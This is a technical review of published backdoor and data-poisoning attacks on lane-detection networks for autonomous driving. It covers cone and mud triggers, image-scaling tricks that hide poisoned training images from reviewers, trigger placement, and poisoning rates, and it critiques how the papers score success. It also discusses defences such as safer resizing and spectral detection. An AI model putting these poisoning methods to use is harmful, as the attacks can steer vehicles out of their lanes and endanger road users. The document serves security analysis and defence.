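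### A score of 53% for doing nothing

A more serious problem is that a model without a backdoor can also have a high attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues' tables give the clean models' accuracy but not their attack success rates, which are the baseline needed for comparison. Their results still provide strong indirect evidence about that baseline.

One of the attacks they compare puts a white patch in the bottom right corner of the image. On PolyLaneNet, this attack scored between 52.6% and 52.9% for a 60-pixel offset in all nine conditions they tested, even when they moved the patch, resized it or added rain. If the patch triggered the backdoor half the time, the score would probably vary more with the patch's position and size. More likely, the network ignored the patch, and about 53% is what PolyLaneNet scores when it draws the lanes correctly.

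The patch's results for the other errors fit this explanation. The table gives average scores across the test conditions for PolyLaneNet.

| Error | White corner patch | Highest of the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | 9.2% | 93.2% |
| Offset | 52.8% | 83.4% |
| Rotation | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Straightening | 86.9% | 87.3% |

The disappearance row is the most informative, because a model that ignores the trigger will rarely miss every lane. The patch scores only 9.2% on that row. It scores much higher on the other errors, where correct lanes can overlap with the false ones.

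The offset score has a similar minimum for the other detectors. None of the 144 offset scores that Zhang and colleagues report, across four detectors, four attacks and nine conditions, is below 50.8%. When a trigger fails in LaneATT or in RESA, a segmentation model, the score falls only to between 51% and 54%. Liao and colleagues used the same offset and threshold with a partly different set of detectors, and their lowest offset score on TuSimple was 53.0%, again for a white corner patch.

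If a clean model scores 53% and a perfect attack scores about 95%, a score of 74% is only halfway between no effect and full success.

### Where the points could come from

Taken literally, the formula should give a clean model a low score for the offset. A clean PolyLaneNet places about 91% of its points within 20 pixels of the true boundary. The false boundary is 60 pixels from the true one, so those points are at least 40 pixels from it and cannot match it. The baseline should be around 10% at most, unless something else in the scoring adds matches.

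Rows with no lane are the most likely cause. A boundary rarely crosses every labelled row, because it may leave the side of the image or end below the horizon. Sato and Chen's version of the TuSimple formula divides by the number of all sampled rows, including those that don't contain the boundary. In *Detecting Lane and Road Markings at A Distance with Perspective Transformer Layers*, Yu, Ren and colleagues (2020) report that the annotations mark empty rows with −2, and say they ignored those rows when re-scoring their own models. This implies that the standard score includes them.

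If the score counts empty rows, a model gets a match for each row it correctly leaves empty. Most of those rows are also empty in the false label, because shifting a line sideways adds no points above or below it. With 48 labelled rows and a boundary that crosses 24, a clean model could miss the false boundary at every point and still score 50%.

Empty rows would barely distort ordinary accuracy, because a good detector gets rows with and without lane points right. This may be why they attract so little attention. Yu and colleagues' re-scoring, which also left out everything above the horizon, lowered the accuracy of their two models by only 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points.

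The scoring code may also allow a larger error on slanted boundaries. A 20-pixel gap measured at right angles to a line becomes 20 / cos θ pixels along an image row, where θ is the line's angle from vertical. If the code scales its allowance this way, the allowance would exceed 60 pixels for any line more than 70.5° from vertical, as the outer boundaries on a wide road can be. The correct prediction for such a line would then match the false one completely. This is more speculative than the point about empty rows, because Zhang and colleagues mention only a fixed 20 pixels. Both points are inferences from the published tables and formulas, and anyone with the code could test them by scoring a clean model.

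### Straight lanes that are already straight

The straightening scores can be explained without a quirk in the code. In LaneATT, the four attacks scored 93.2%, 93.2%, 93.2% and 93.3% for straightening, presumably because most of the lanes were already straight. Their triggers were far from equally effective, since the same attacks scored between 70% and 93% for the offset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a "significant overlap" between predictions on triggered and ordinary images might explain the high straightening scores.

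They poisoned only images that contained curved lanes, but a curve can be nearly straight by this measure. On a bend with a radius of R metres, a straight line that starts along the lane is off by about Z² / 2R metres after Z metres. For a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, that is 0.8 metres at 40 metres, or exactly 20 pixels for the camera with a 1,000-pixel focal length. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and its image extends 300 pixels below the horizon, the first 40 metres take up seven-eighths of those 300 pixels. A clean model that followed the bend perfectly would match the "straightened" boundary in nearly all of those rows.

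Small rotations have the same problem near the pivot. When a vertical boundary is turned by 4.5°, a point h rows above the pivot moves sideways by h × tan 4.5°, which reaches 20 pixels only at h = 254. If the boundary is 420 rows tall, about 60% of the false boundary lies within 20 pixels of the true one. The share is smaller for slanted boundaries. The best attack's 67.4% for rotation in PolyLaneNet may therefore be only a few points above the baseline.

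### What a sound report would include

A report should include a clean model's success score on images with the trigger as a baseline, just as Han and colleagues give the rotation angle for clean models. Testing the backdoored model on images without the trigger is also useful, but it cannot show whether mud or cones would have confused a clean model. The 57% success score that Liao and colleagues report for 100 photographs of real cones is hard to interpret because they give no clean model's score for comparison.

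Researchers could also remove most of the overlap by scoring only points where the true and false boundaries are more than 40 pixels apart, because no prediction there can be within 20 pixels of both. For straightening, this would limit the test to bends sharp enough for the error to matter.

Results per image are necessary because the formula pools points from the whole test set. With a baseline of 53% and a ceiling of 95%, an average of 74% could mean that the attack succeeds completely in half the images and fails in the rest, or that every image has some points on the false lane and some on the true one. Under TuSimple's existing rule, a predicted line counts as correct only if at least 85% of its points match. To separate the two cases, an image could count as a successful attack when both boundaries of the car's own lane meet that standard against the false label.

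None of these scores shows where the car would go. Sato and Chen propose measuring the largest distance between the car and the centre of its lane:

max |L_t − C_t| over all times t up to T

Here L_t is the car's sideways position and C_t is the centre of the lane. The detector's output steers a simulated car, so each error changes the next camera image. In tests with physical test-time attacks on all four types of detector, TuSimple accuracy had almost no correlation with this distance (at most 0.08, not statistically significant). In the examples given, SCNN, a segmentation model, always had higher accuracy under attack than PolyLaneNet, even though SCNN's lines were badly disrupted and PolyLaneNet's kept the car closer to the centre.

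Simulating a drive for every test image takes a lot of computation. Sato and Chen therefore also offer a version that needs less, in which the detector's output steers the car for one step and the car then follows the true lane. The score is the largest deviation divided by the number of steps. Its correlation with the full simulation was at least 0.38, and it requires only one camera image and the position of the true lane centre.

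## Traffic cones as a trigger for lane detection

The first physical backdoor against lane detectors used two traffic cones. In *Clean-Annotation Backdoor Attack against Lane Detection Systems in the Wild*, an early version of the cone study, Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier physical backdoors had all targeted classifiers. Lane detection has no class label to swap, so they found two ways to make the annotated lane boundary differ from the road in the image. In one, neither the image nor the annotation looks wrong to a reviewer.

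### Two cones, one of them fallen

The trigger had to look ordinary, so that neither a developer checking training images nor a passenger in the car would find it suspicious. It also had to be rare, but traffic cones are common, so Han and colleagues fixed both their arrangement (one upright and one lying on its side, close together) and their position (in the adjacent lane, near the boundary). This combination is unusual even at roadworks, where there are many cones and some fall over.

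A network may not learn the exact trigger the attacker intended. If cones appear beside the lane only in the poisoned images, the rule "something orange next to the boundary" fits the training data as well as "one upright cone and one fallen cone". The dataset tests compared images with the complete trigger to images without any trigger, so they don't show whether an ordinary row of cones would also change the predicted lane. If it did, the developer might discover the backdoor the first time the car passes roadworks. Position seems to matter, since Zhang and colleagues found that the attack loses most of its effect when the cones are moved.

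Liao and colleagues also question whether the trigger is discreet, arguing that people can easily recognise an object that always appears in the same place.

### False annotations

In the simpler kind of poisoning, the attacker pastes the cones into a training image and redraws the boundary next to them so that it veers into the neighbouring lane. The other boundaries stay correct.

Han and colleagues poisoned between 20 and 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images (0.55% to 2.8%). They trained four detectors on the poisoned data, one from each main family: SCNN (segmentation), LaneATT (anchors), UltraFast (row-wise classification) and PolyLaneNet (polynomials).

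The average rotation angle between the true and predicted directions of the lane was 18.5° to 25.7° on images with the cones and 0.5° to 2.7° on clean images. If the far end of the lane is 420 pixels above the bottom of the image, a rotation of 18.5° moves it sideways by about 141 pixels (420 × tan 18.5°). A rotation of 2.7° moves it by about 20 pixels, which TuSimple's scoring would accept.

Each test set had only 50 images with the cones. The difference between 2.7° and 18.5° is too large to be due to chance, but 50 images are too few to rank the detectors with confidence. If the angle had a standard deviation of 10° across images, the average over 50 images would have a standard error of 10 / √50 ≈ 1.4°.

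The attack worked nearly as well with 20 poisoned images as with 100 when measured by rotation. The early version of the study also reports accuracy, which here means the share of predicted boundary points that are close to the true ones. The amount of poisoning matters more for some detectors by that measure. The table shows accuracy on images with the cones.

| Poisoned images | SCNN | LaneATT | UltraFast | PolyLaneNet |
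|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 89.8% |
| 20 | 87.0% | 76.5% | 71.6% | 75.3% |
| 40 | 82.0% | 76.2% | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| 60 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| 80 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 68.9% | 75.8% |
| 100 | 71.0% | 75.8% | 67.9% | 66.3% |

In an image with four boundaries, getting one completely wrong lowers accuracy by about a quarter, from 95% to 71%. LaneATT and UltraFast came close to that level with 20 poisoned images, so more poisoning could not lower their accuracy much further. SCNN reached that level only with 100. PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose and fell as the number of poisoned images increased, which suggests that chance differences between training runs also affected the results.

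The top row may not be a true baseline. For every detector, the accuracy given for images with the cones matches the accuracy on clean images to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if both had been measured. The rotation angle does have a measured baseline of under 1°, at least for LaneATT.

The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. The largest drop was two percentage points, for PolyLaneNet with 100 poisoned images. LaneATT and UltraFast lost at most half a point.

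An attacker who needs only 20 images is also harder to catch. A reviewer who checks a random 3% of the training images has about a 46% chance of seeing at least one of the 20.

Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt the attack to compare it with their own. They trained four detectors, including LaneATT and PolyLaneNet, to shift the lanes sideways by 60 pixels when the cones appeared. With the cones in their usual place, 89% to 96% of the points matched the false lane. An attack with no effect seems to score about 53% on this measure. This is good evidence that the cones work as a trigger on images from the same dataset. But they poisoned 10% of the training set, so their result doesn't confirm that 20 images are enough.

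### The 96% success rate

In their introduction, Han and colleagues claim a success rate of "about 96%" with less than 3% of the data poisoned. None of their tables contains this figure.

The early version has a definition that could have produced it. For each boundary, the researchers calculate the relative loss of accuracy when the cones appear:

D = (a − a′) / a

Here a is the accuracy without the cones and a′ is the accuracy with them. An image counts as a success if D reaches a chosen threshold for at least one boundary. The success rate was close to 100% for LaneATT and UltraFast at several thresholds, and lower for SCNN. Han and colleagues do not explain the 96% figure, which could be an average over detectors or the result at one threshold.

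Whether D is measured on the worst boundary or on the average of all boundaries can change whether an attack counts as successful. Suppose an image has four boundaries, each detected with 95% accuracy, and the cones reduce one of them to 38%. For that boundary, D is (95 − 38) / 95 = 60%. The average accuracy over all four falls only from 95% to about 81%, a relative loss of 15%. With a threshold of 20%, the attack succeeds only if D is measured on the worst boundary.

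In the final version, Han and colleagues kept the 96% claim but moved the success rate to an appendix, where they count all the boundaries and call the resulting rates "very low". They argue that this measure is unfair because the attack affects only the car's own lane, and that any threshold would be arbitrary. Both objections are reasonable, but the 96% still has no definition. The rotation angles are a better summary of what the attack achieved.

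### Images that change when they shrink

Anyone who looks closely at a falsely annotated image can see that the boundary is in the wrong place, so clean-annotation poisoning uses images whose annotations look correct. The attacker supplies an image that appears to show, for example, a right-hand bend with no cones, and the annotation follows that bend. Before training, software shrinks the image to the size the detector accepts. The shrunken image shows a left-hand bend with two cones beside the lane, but the annotation still describes a right-hand bend. The network learns to draw a right-hand bend when cones appear beside a left-hand one.

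*Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) had already used this trick to hide backdoors in classifiers. It works because many resizing functions ignore most of the image. If software shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16 old ones. The simplest function, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and discards the others. The network receives only the copied pixels, while a person looking at the original mostly sees the discarded ones.

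Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit for the share r of pixels that affect the result:

r ≤ (σ_h × σ_v) / (β_h × β_v)

β is the factor by which the image shrinks, σ is the width in pixels of the window that the function uses for each new pixel, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a window of 1. Bilinear scaling, which blends neighbouring pixels, has a window of 2 in the image libraries OpenCV and TensorFlow. The smaller r is, the fewer pixels an attacker has to change and the less a person will notice.

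TuSimple images are 1280 × 720 pixels. The table applies this limit to the detectors that Han and colleagues used, capping percentages at 100% in either direction.

| Detector | Input size | Shrinking factor, width and height | Pixels used, nearest-neighbour | Pixels used, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 512 × 288 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 16% | 64% |
| LaneATT | 640 × 360 | 2 and 2 | 25% | 100% |
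| UltraFast | 800 × 288 | 1.6 and 2.5 | 25% | 80% |
| PolyLaneNet | 320 × 180 | 4 and 4 | 6% | 25% |

These conditions make it hard to hide a second road. Quiring and colleagues asked 36 people what they could see in manipulated images. Even with the vulnerable scaling functions, participants missed most of the hidden pictures only when the image shrank more than fivefold. In one example, a hidden cat was visible at a factor of 4 with a two-pixel window. A careful reviewer would therefore probably see traces of the second road in many of the cone images.

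However, the hidden and visible pictures in that test were unrelated. Two motorway scenes have sky and tarmac in much the same places, so a bend hidden in a motorway image may be harder to notice than an unrelated picture. Han and colleagues describe their altered images as visually similar to the originals but don't measure how often people notice the difference.

### Guessing the resizing function

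The attacker has to prepare each image for a particular resizing function and output size. If the developer uses a different combination, the hidden road does not appear properly and the image is useless to the attacker. An attacker who doesn't know which detector the developer uses therefore has to guess the function and size.

Han and colleagues consider this a minor obstacle. Only a few resizing functions are in common use, so the attacker could prepare images for each function and submit them all. The researchers argue that images that don't match the developer's software would harm neither the attack nor the model.

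This argument covers the resizing functions but not the input sizes, and the paper's four detectors have four different input sizes. Three functions and four sizes make 12 combinations. At 100 images per combination, the attacker would have to alter 1,200 images, a third of TuSimple's training set. Even at 20 images per combination, the total would be 240, or 6.6% of the set. Clean-annotation poisoning therefore depends much more on knowing the developer's software than poisoning with false annotations does, because a false annotation stays false however the software shrinks the image.

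### A larger angle but a smaller loss of accuracy

Han and colleagues tested clean-annotation poisoning in both directions, making left-hand bends look like right-hand ones and the reverse. For each direction, they made the poisoned images from 100 left-hand and 100 right-hand bends in the training set. The average rotation was 21.3° to 34.9°, larger than with false annotations.

The accuracy results support the opposite conclusion. When the cones appeared on left-hand bends, accuracy fell by about six points for both SCNN (from 95.1% to 89.1%) and LaneATT (from 94.2% to 88.4%). With 100 falsely annotated images, both had lost about 20 points. The figures for UltraFast and PolyLaneNet are hard to use because the two versions of the study appear to swap them. On clean images, the early version gives 96.6% for UltraFast and 93.5% for PolyLaneNet, and the final version reverses the two figures.

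The two measures disagree because they cover different parts of the lane. Han and colleagues explain that false annotations make the predicted boundary wrong directly in front of the car, whereas clean-annotation poisoning leaves it correct up to the cones and bends it only beyond them. With clean-annotation poisoning, most of the predicted points are still correct, so accuracy stays high. The rotation angle depends only on the far end of the lane, where the error is greatest, so a larger angle doesn't mean that a car would leave its lane sooner.

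### Safer resizing

Developers can block clean-annotation poisoning by changing how they shrink images. Area scaling averages all the pixels in each block equally, so no small group of pixels controls the result. The Pillow image library widens the window of pixels it uses as the image shrinks, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. When Quiring and colleagues attacked Pillow's bilinear and bicubic functions, people always noticed the hidden picture.

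A developer's exposure depends partly on default settings. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes OpenCV and TensorFlow as vulnerable by default, and PyTorch, which used Pillow, as less so. In August 2020, Konrad Rieck, one of Quiring's co-authors, said in a TU Braunschweig press release that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind.

Another defence uses neighbouring pixels to reconstruct those that the resizing function will use, but Han and colleagues show an example in which the cones survived a median filter of this type. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* reports that most scaling defences fail when an attacker also exploits weaknesses in the model. That result concerns test-time attacks, so it provides little evidence about poisoned training images.

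Area scaling takes longer than the vulnerable functions, which could be a problem in a car that must shrink every camera frame. A developer who wants to keep a faster function can instead check the training set once. The altered pixels lie at regular intervals, which leaves peaks at predictable places in the image's frequency spectrum. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, detected 99% to 100% of the attacks that replaced a whole photograph, as the cone attack does. An attacker who knows about the frequency test can evade it, so Quiring and colleagues recommend combining it with a direct comparison of the pixels.

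A developer could also review the annotations on the shrunken images instead of the originals. They would then see a left-hand bend, two cones and a boundary that turns right, and the error would be as visible as an ordinary false annotation.

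## Mud patches and computer-generated triggers for lane detection

The cone trigger has a fixed arrangement and position, but objects shift, grow larger and change brightness in the camera image as a car drives past them. Two later attacks are designed to handle these changes. BadLANE, by Zhang and colleagues, uses mud of no particular shape. DBALD, by Liao and colleagues, uses an image generator to add a cone or a patch of mud to the part of the road where the lane detector is most sensitive. Both attacks risk being discovered, because a trigger that works in more conditions is also more likely to appear by accident.

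### Brown pixels of any shape

Zhang and colleagues define a trigger as a set of pixels:

T = { q[(w, h), c] : (w, h) ∈ R, c ∈ C }

Here q is a pixel at position (w, h) with colour c, R is the region the trigger occupies, and C is the set of colours it may have. For the two cones, every pixel has a fixed position and colour. In BadLANE, the colours are muddy browns and the pixels form a different pattern each time.

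Because the mud's shape varies between poisoned images, the network can learn little about the trigger except its colour and amount. If the mud forms a stripe in one image and three blobs in the next, the network can recognise both by the amount of brown, but not by a shared outline. It should therefore respond to splashes it has never seen, and to the same splash from a new angle, since a change of viewpoint alters a patch's outline more than its colour. Zhang and colleagues intend the trigger to work as dirt on the camera lens as well as on the road.

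Light is harder to deal with because the same mud looks almost black at dusk and pale in strong sun. Zhang and colleagues use meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Here the tasks are different weather and lighting conditions. The researchers train generators for these conditions, and each produces patterns that already include the effect of, say, bright sunlight. They use these patterns as a starting point for the mud in the poisoned images, which then cover conditions the original dataset may lack.

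### The cones in a new position

To show why this was needed, Zhang and colleagues retested the cones on LaneATT, using the 60-pixel offset. The success rate is again the share of points that match the false lane. It seems to be about 53% for a model that ignores the trigger and about 95% for a perfect attack. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between 53% and 95% each result covers.

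| Trigger | Attack success rate | Progress from no effect to full success |
|---|---|---|
| Cones, as in training | 94.2% | 98% |
| Cones, from another viewpoint | 64.1% | 26% |
| Cones, moved | 55.3% | 5% |
| Cones, in sunlight | 51.4% | none |
| BadLANE's mud, average over conditions | 92.8% | 95% |

The 51.4% success rate in sunlight probably means that the backdoor has stopped working, not that it still works half the time. The 53% is an estimate, but an error of a few points would not change this conclusion. BadLANE is far more robust than the cones on this test.

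The weakness may come from the attacker pasting the cones in only one spot, rather than from the cones themselves. A network trained on those images does not have to learn to respond to cones elsewhere. The mug attack, *DETOUR*, avoids this by varying the mug's place, size and angle in the training images. An attacker could presumably do the same with cones and keep a trigger that is more distinctive than mud.

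### Painting the trigger where the detector is sensitive

DBALD varies the position of the trigger too, but the attacker calculates it separately for each image, using a detector of the same type as the victim's. A segmentation program first marks the road surface, and a window sliding over it yields about 100 to 400 places where the trigger could go. For every pixel, the attacker then computes

M(i, j) = Σₖ |∂L / ∂x(i, j, k)|

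where x(i, j, k) is the brightness of the pixel in colour channel k and L is the detector's error. Each term measures how much the error would change if that channel became slightly brighter. If the values for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the pixel scores 0.6. The trigger goes in the window with the highest scores.

The choice of L depends on the false lane the attacker wants. Lane detectors typically have one error term for whether a boundary exists and another for where it runs. DBALD uses the existence term to make lanes disappear and the location term to shift or rotate them. The two terms often point to different parts of the same road.

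A diffusion model then adds the object to the image. These models start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image that fits a text prompt remains. Liao and colleagues used prompts such as "Add a small traffic cone". At every second step, the model changes only a square of 40 × 40 pixels and restores the rest of the picture to the original. The other steps apply to the whole picture, which helps the cone blend in but can bend a nearby lane marking or leave only half of a car. The researchers therefore added one penalty for changes to the lane markings and another for changes to the surrounding traffic and scenery.

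DBALD's triggers are hard to tell from real objects. A program for detecting generated images flagged less than 3% of its poisoned images, compared with nearly 60% of BadLANE's. However, a reviewer could still spot the false annotation, even if the cone looks real.

### A harder dataset

TuSimple consists mostly of motorway scenes. Liao and colleagues also used CULane, where pedestrians, junctions and other traffic make lanes harder to find. They poisoned 10% of the training images for each attack. The table gives the attack success rate on CULane, averaged over disappearance, rotation and offset. For disappearance, the rate is the share of lanes that vanish.

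| Detector | White corner square | Cones | BadLANE | DBALD | Clean accuracy, no backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 46.7% | 63.7% | 54.6% | 76.4% | 75.0% |
| ADNet | 55.3% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% | 85.5% |
| SCNN | 66.9% | 67.1% | 66.4% | 70.7% | 69.8% |
| RESA | 66.3% | 69.1% | 68.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

The cones outperformed BadLANE on all four detectors, though only narrowly on SCNN and RESA. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, because the cones stayed in the position they had during training. A fixed object is easier for a network to learn than scattered mud, and the retest measures how well a network learns each trigger, not how well the trigger works when the view changes, which BadLANE was designed to handle. Liao and colleagues describe their version of BadLANE as 900 pixels drawn from a 100 × 100 area and do not mention its meta-learning, so they may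 have tested a simpler attack than the original.

In the DBALD abstract, Liao and colleagues claim an average improvement of 10.87% over existing methods. That figure matches DBALD's lead over BadLANE on CULane, averaged over the four detectors, but the cones were a stronger rival there, and DBALD's lead over them averages about 6 percentage points. The calculation also seems to contain a small error, since they give DBALD's average for LaneATT as 77.2%, but the three results behind it average 76.4%.

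### How much of the score comes from the backdoor

Liao and colleagues give no baseline success score, but they report how accurately detectors without a backdoor find the true lanes when the trigger is in the picture. On CULane, the trigger lowered the accuracy of every such detector by less than 0.6 percentage points, so it does not confuse them. The baseline is therefore roughly the success score a detector gets for drawing the lanes correctly.

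In a test of smaller triggers, the offset attack on LaneATT scored only 32.2% when the mud had to fit into 10 × 10 pixels. A LaneATT model without a backdoor probably scores no higher, because even a weak trigger should move the lanes towards the false position. That 32.2% is much lower than the 53% on TuSimple, perhaps because the two datasets treat image rows without a lane differently.

Attack scores on CULane also have an upper limit. LaneATT gets only 75% of points right on clean CULane images, and it is unlikely to draw a shifted boundary where it cannot find the real one, so a perfect offset attack should score about 75%. DBALD's 74.2% is close to that. BadLANE's 54.2% is at least halfway between no effect and full success, and the 63.7% for cones is at least three-quarters of the way. BadLANE therefore worked on CULane, though clearly less well than on TuSimple.

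SCNN's results are harder to interpret because a plain white square in the corner scored as well as BadLANE, which could mean that both triggers work or that neither does. The disappearance results suggest that both work. SCNN lost 74% of lanes with the white square and 72% with BadLANE, and a model that normally gets 70% of points right would not miss so many lanes without a working trigger. If so, SCNN learned almost any trigger when a tenth of its training images contained one, and the differences between the attacks on it are too small to mean much.

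Some backdoors also reduced accuracy on clean images. BadLANE lowered RESA's clean accuracy on CULane by 6.2 percentage points, and the cone-triggered backdoor lowered it by 7.6. DBALD's largest loss was 3.1 points, on ADNet. A developer who could compare the model with an earlier version might investigate a drop of 6 points.

### What the calculated position adds

An annotation firm may not know which detector the victim will use, so it matters how much less effective DBALD is without the calculated mud position. Liao and colleagues measured the offset attack again with the mud placed at random during poisoning.

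On LaneATT, random placement lowered the score by only 3.2 points, to about 71%, still well above BadLANE's 54.2%. Most of DBALD's lead there must come from the painted mud. On RESA, random placement lowered the score from 76.9% to 69.4%, almost exactly the score of the cones and even the white square, so position accounts for nearly all of the lead. Using positions calculated for LaneATT to attack RESA gave 71.5%, only slightly better than random placement.

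The researchers also tried to show directly that the network attends to the trigger. They used gradients to measure how much of the network's "attention" fell on the trigger region, and found 47.4% with a well-placed trigger and 44.1% with a randomly placed one. The figure was already 41.6% in a clean image, so this is weak evidence that the network had memorised the position.

On a real road, an attacker could not keep the trigger in the best position, because the most sensitive region varies from image to image and a patch of mud moves down the image as the car approaches. The scores for random placement are probably a better guide to what a real attacker could expect.

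### Fewer poisoned images

Liao and colleagues repeated the offset attack on CULane with different poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | LaneATT, success | LaneATT, clean accuracy | RESA, success | RESA, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.3% | 75.3% | 68.2% | 80.0% |
| 3% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 74.9% | 79.2% |
| 5% | 73.5% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 79.1% |
| 10% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 76.9% | 77.4% |
| 15% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 76.5% | 77.2% |

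Most of the gain comes between 1% and 3%. Going higher gains the attacker only about two more points and adds thousands of false annotations that a reviewer could find. Even at 1%, the LaneATT score is twice the 32% maximum for a model without the backdoor.

The reported 1% poisoning rate corresponds to 177 images, but 1% of CULane's 88,880 training images is 889. The researchers may have trained on a fifth of the dataset, or 17,776 images, 1% of which is just under 178. If they used all of it, 177 images would be a poisoning rate of 0.2%, and the attack would be considerably more efficient than it appears from the table. At six seconds per image, painting 177 triggers takes less than 20 minutes.

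### Trigger size on a real road

The mud patch has to be large enough for the attack to work well. On LaneATT, the offset attack scored 32.2% with a trigger of 10 × 10 pixels, more than 50% with 20 × 20, 74.2% with 40 × 40 and 70.6% with 50 × 50. Liao and colleagues attribute the small drop at 50 × 50 to large triggers disturbing the scene and making the detector less accurate.

Mud on the road is at a disadvantage here because it is flat. Take the example camera from earlier, with a focal length f of 1,000 pixels, mounted at a height h of 1.5 metres. A square metre of road Z metres ahead covers about

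f² × h / Z³ pixels

which is 1,500 pixels at 10 metres, 188 at 20 metres and 56 at 30 metres. If a backdoor needs 900 brown pixels, the number in the BadLANE retest, then 0.6 square metres of mud is enough at 10 metres, but at 30 metres it takes 16 square metres. That camera cannot see the road closer than 5 metres. At 50 km/h, the smaller patch would therefore have enough pixels for only about a third of a second.

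A cone stands upright, so its area in pixels falls with the square of the distance, not the cube. Mud on the lens stays the same size, but an attacker would have to get it onto a particular car, and the driver or a cleaning system could remove it.

### Shade, glare and darkness

CULane's test images are sorted by condition, so Liao and colleagues could test the offset attack in different light without simulating the lighting. Mud scored 67.5% to 77.1% in normal light and 62.2% to 72.3% at night, depending on the detector. At night, cones scored 2.7 to 3.9 points higher than mud on all four detectors, presumably because they are easier to see.

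Some of the loss at night is unrelated to the trigger. RESA's clean accuracy also fell, from 84.8% in normal light to 77.4% at night, and when a detector misses more lanes, the attack has fewer to shift.

In glare, DBALD's cones still scored 64.0% to 73.3%, whereas the earlier cones failed completely in sunlight. The two tests used different datasets and lighting, so they are not directly comparable. But CULane already contains dark and dazzling scenes, so an attacker who poisons images from all of them may not need meta-learning to make a trigger work in varied light.

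### Accidental activation

BadLANE gives up the protection of a rare trigger because it is meant to respond to any large enough splash of mud. The single small cone used in DBALD is also much more common than one upright and one fallen cone in a set position.

Liao and colleagues address this problem with a filter based on LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two pieces of an image look, where 0 means identical. Every new trigger must differ from ordinary objects in the clean images by more than 0.15 and from the existing triggers by less than 0.15. With this threshold, they report a false-positive rate "as low as 8.2%" on clean data such as TuSimple.

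As the paper describes it, this is how often the filter mistakes an ordinary pattern for a trigger, not how often a backdoored car would draw a false lane. The accuracy results also suggest that the models misfired less often than the filter did. If 8.2% of clean TuSimple images had activated the offset backdoor, and accuracy on each had dropped from about 97% to about 53%, average accuracy would have fallen by 3.6 points. It fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the detector.

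The researchers add that cone-like shapes appear in only 129 clean images and mud-like textures in none. They do not name the dataset, and the significance of the 129 images depends heavily on which one they used. The table gives the equivalent time for each possible dataset, assuming two hours of driving a day and scenes like those in the dataset.

| Figure | Share | Time in two hours of driving |
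|---|---|---|
| Filter errors, if they applied to camera frames | 8.2% | 9.8 minutes |
| 129 images in TuSimple's training set (3,626) | 3.6% | 4.3 minutes |
| 129 images in a fifth of CULane's (17,776) | 0.73% | 52 seconds |
| 129 images in all of CULane's (88,880) | 0.15% | 10 seconds |

The last three rows show how long a cone-like shape would be in view. The car would follow a false lane for only part of that time, because most of those cones would be in the wrong place or too small to set off the backdoor. They also have correct annotations, so the network learns from them that some cones don't affect the lane. But ten seconds a day still adds up to an hour in a year, and roadworks would concentrate that time into a few trips.

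Mud is the greater risk to the attacker because the clean images contain none. The network has no training examples from which to learn to ignore ordinary mud, and tests on clean images would not reveal whether it reacts to mud. Clean accuracy on TuSimple and CULane is therefore no evidence that a mud backdoor would stay hidden on a farm road or near a building site.

Test drives might reveal a backdoor triggered by mud. Suppose a car meets a large enough patch of mud every 1,000 kilometres and one patch in ten sets off the backdoor. Over 100,000 kilometres of testing, the developer should see about ten false lanes, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. These rates are guesses, but the conclusion holds unless mud is far rarer or the backdoor far more selective. Dirt on the lens would be even easier to notice, since the false lane could persist until someone cleaned the lens.

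A developer could see ten false lanes without realizing there was a backdoor, because lane detectors make mistakes anyway. A developer who noticed the pattern would probably conclude that mud hides the lane markings, and would naturally add correctly annotated images of muddy roads to the training set. This would also weaken the backdoor, even though nobody had discovered it.

Accidental activation is less of a problem for an attacker who only wants to make a manufacturer's cars unreliable, but it increases the danger to everyone else on the road because a car could follow a false lane with no attacker nearby.

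### More recent attacks on related systems

DBALD appears to be the most recent published backdoor attack on camera-based lane detectors as of October 2026. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) examines backdoors in a related driving-perception task, semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, pedestrian or vehicle. Lane detectors such as SCNN and RESA also classify pixels, so similar attacks might work on them, but they output a set of thin lines rather than a map of the whole scene.

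*MOBA* (2025) describes a lidar trigger made of a particular material instead of a particular shape. The attacker simulates how the material reflects laser light and adds the effect to a small part of the training data. Objects then shrink or disappear from the detector's output when the real material is present. The attack also worked on models that combine lidar with a camera, so adding a second sensor may not remove a backdoor if the attacker can poison the data for both. But the attack targets objects such as cars, and a lidar model with this backdoor could still find the edge of the road correctly.

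## Tests of backdoored lane detectors on vehicles and closed roads

Three research groups have tested backdoored lane detectors using physical triggers and real cameras. Han et al. and Zhang et al. let the detector steer a vehicle, while Liao et al. only collected images. The only driving speed any of them reports is 1 km/h.

### A wrong turn into the trees

Han and colleagues tested backdoored lane detectors on two vehicles, Baidu's Apollo D-Kit and a small ground vehicle from Weston Robot. They drove in a car park and on a campus road, with two real traffic cones as the trigger. At a right-hand bend, the ground vehicle's detector showed the lane curving left. The vehicle turned left and hit the trees beside the road.

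Han and colleagues had poisoned the detector in this test, SCNN, with correctly annotated images that change when software shrinks them. The crash shows that a backdoor planted this way can respond to real cones seen through a real camera. The researchers also report success with the Apollo vehicle, but they don't describe it leaving its lane. For the attack that uses false annotations, they show example predictions from all four of their detectors on a real road.

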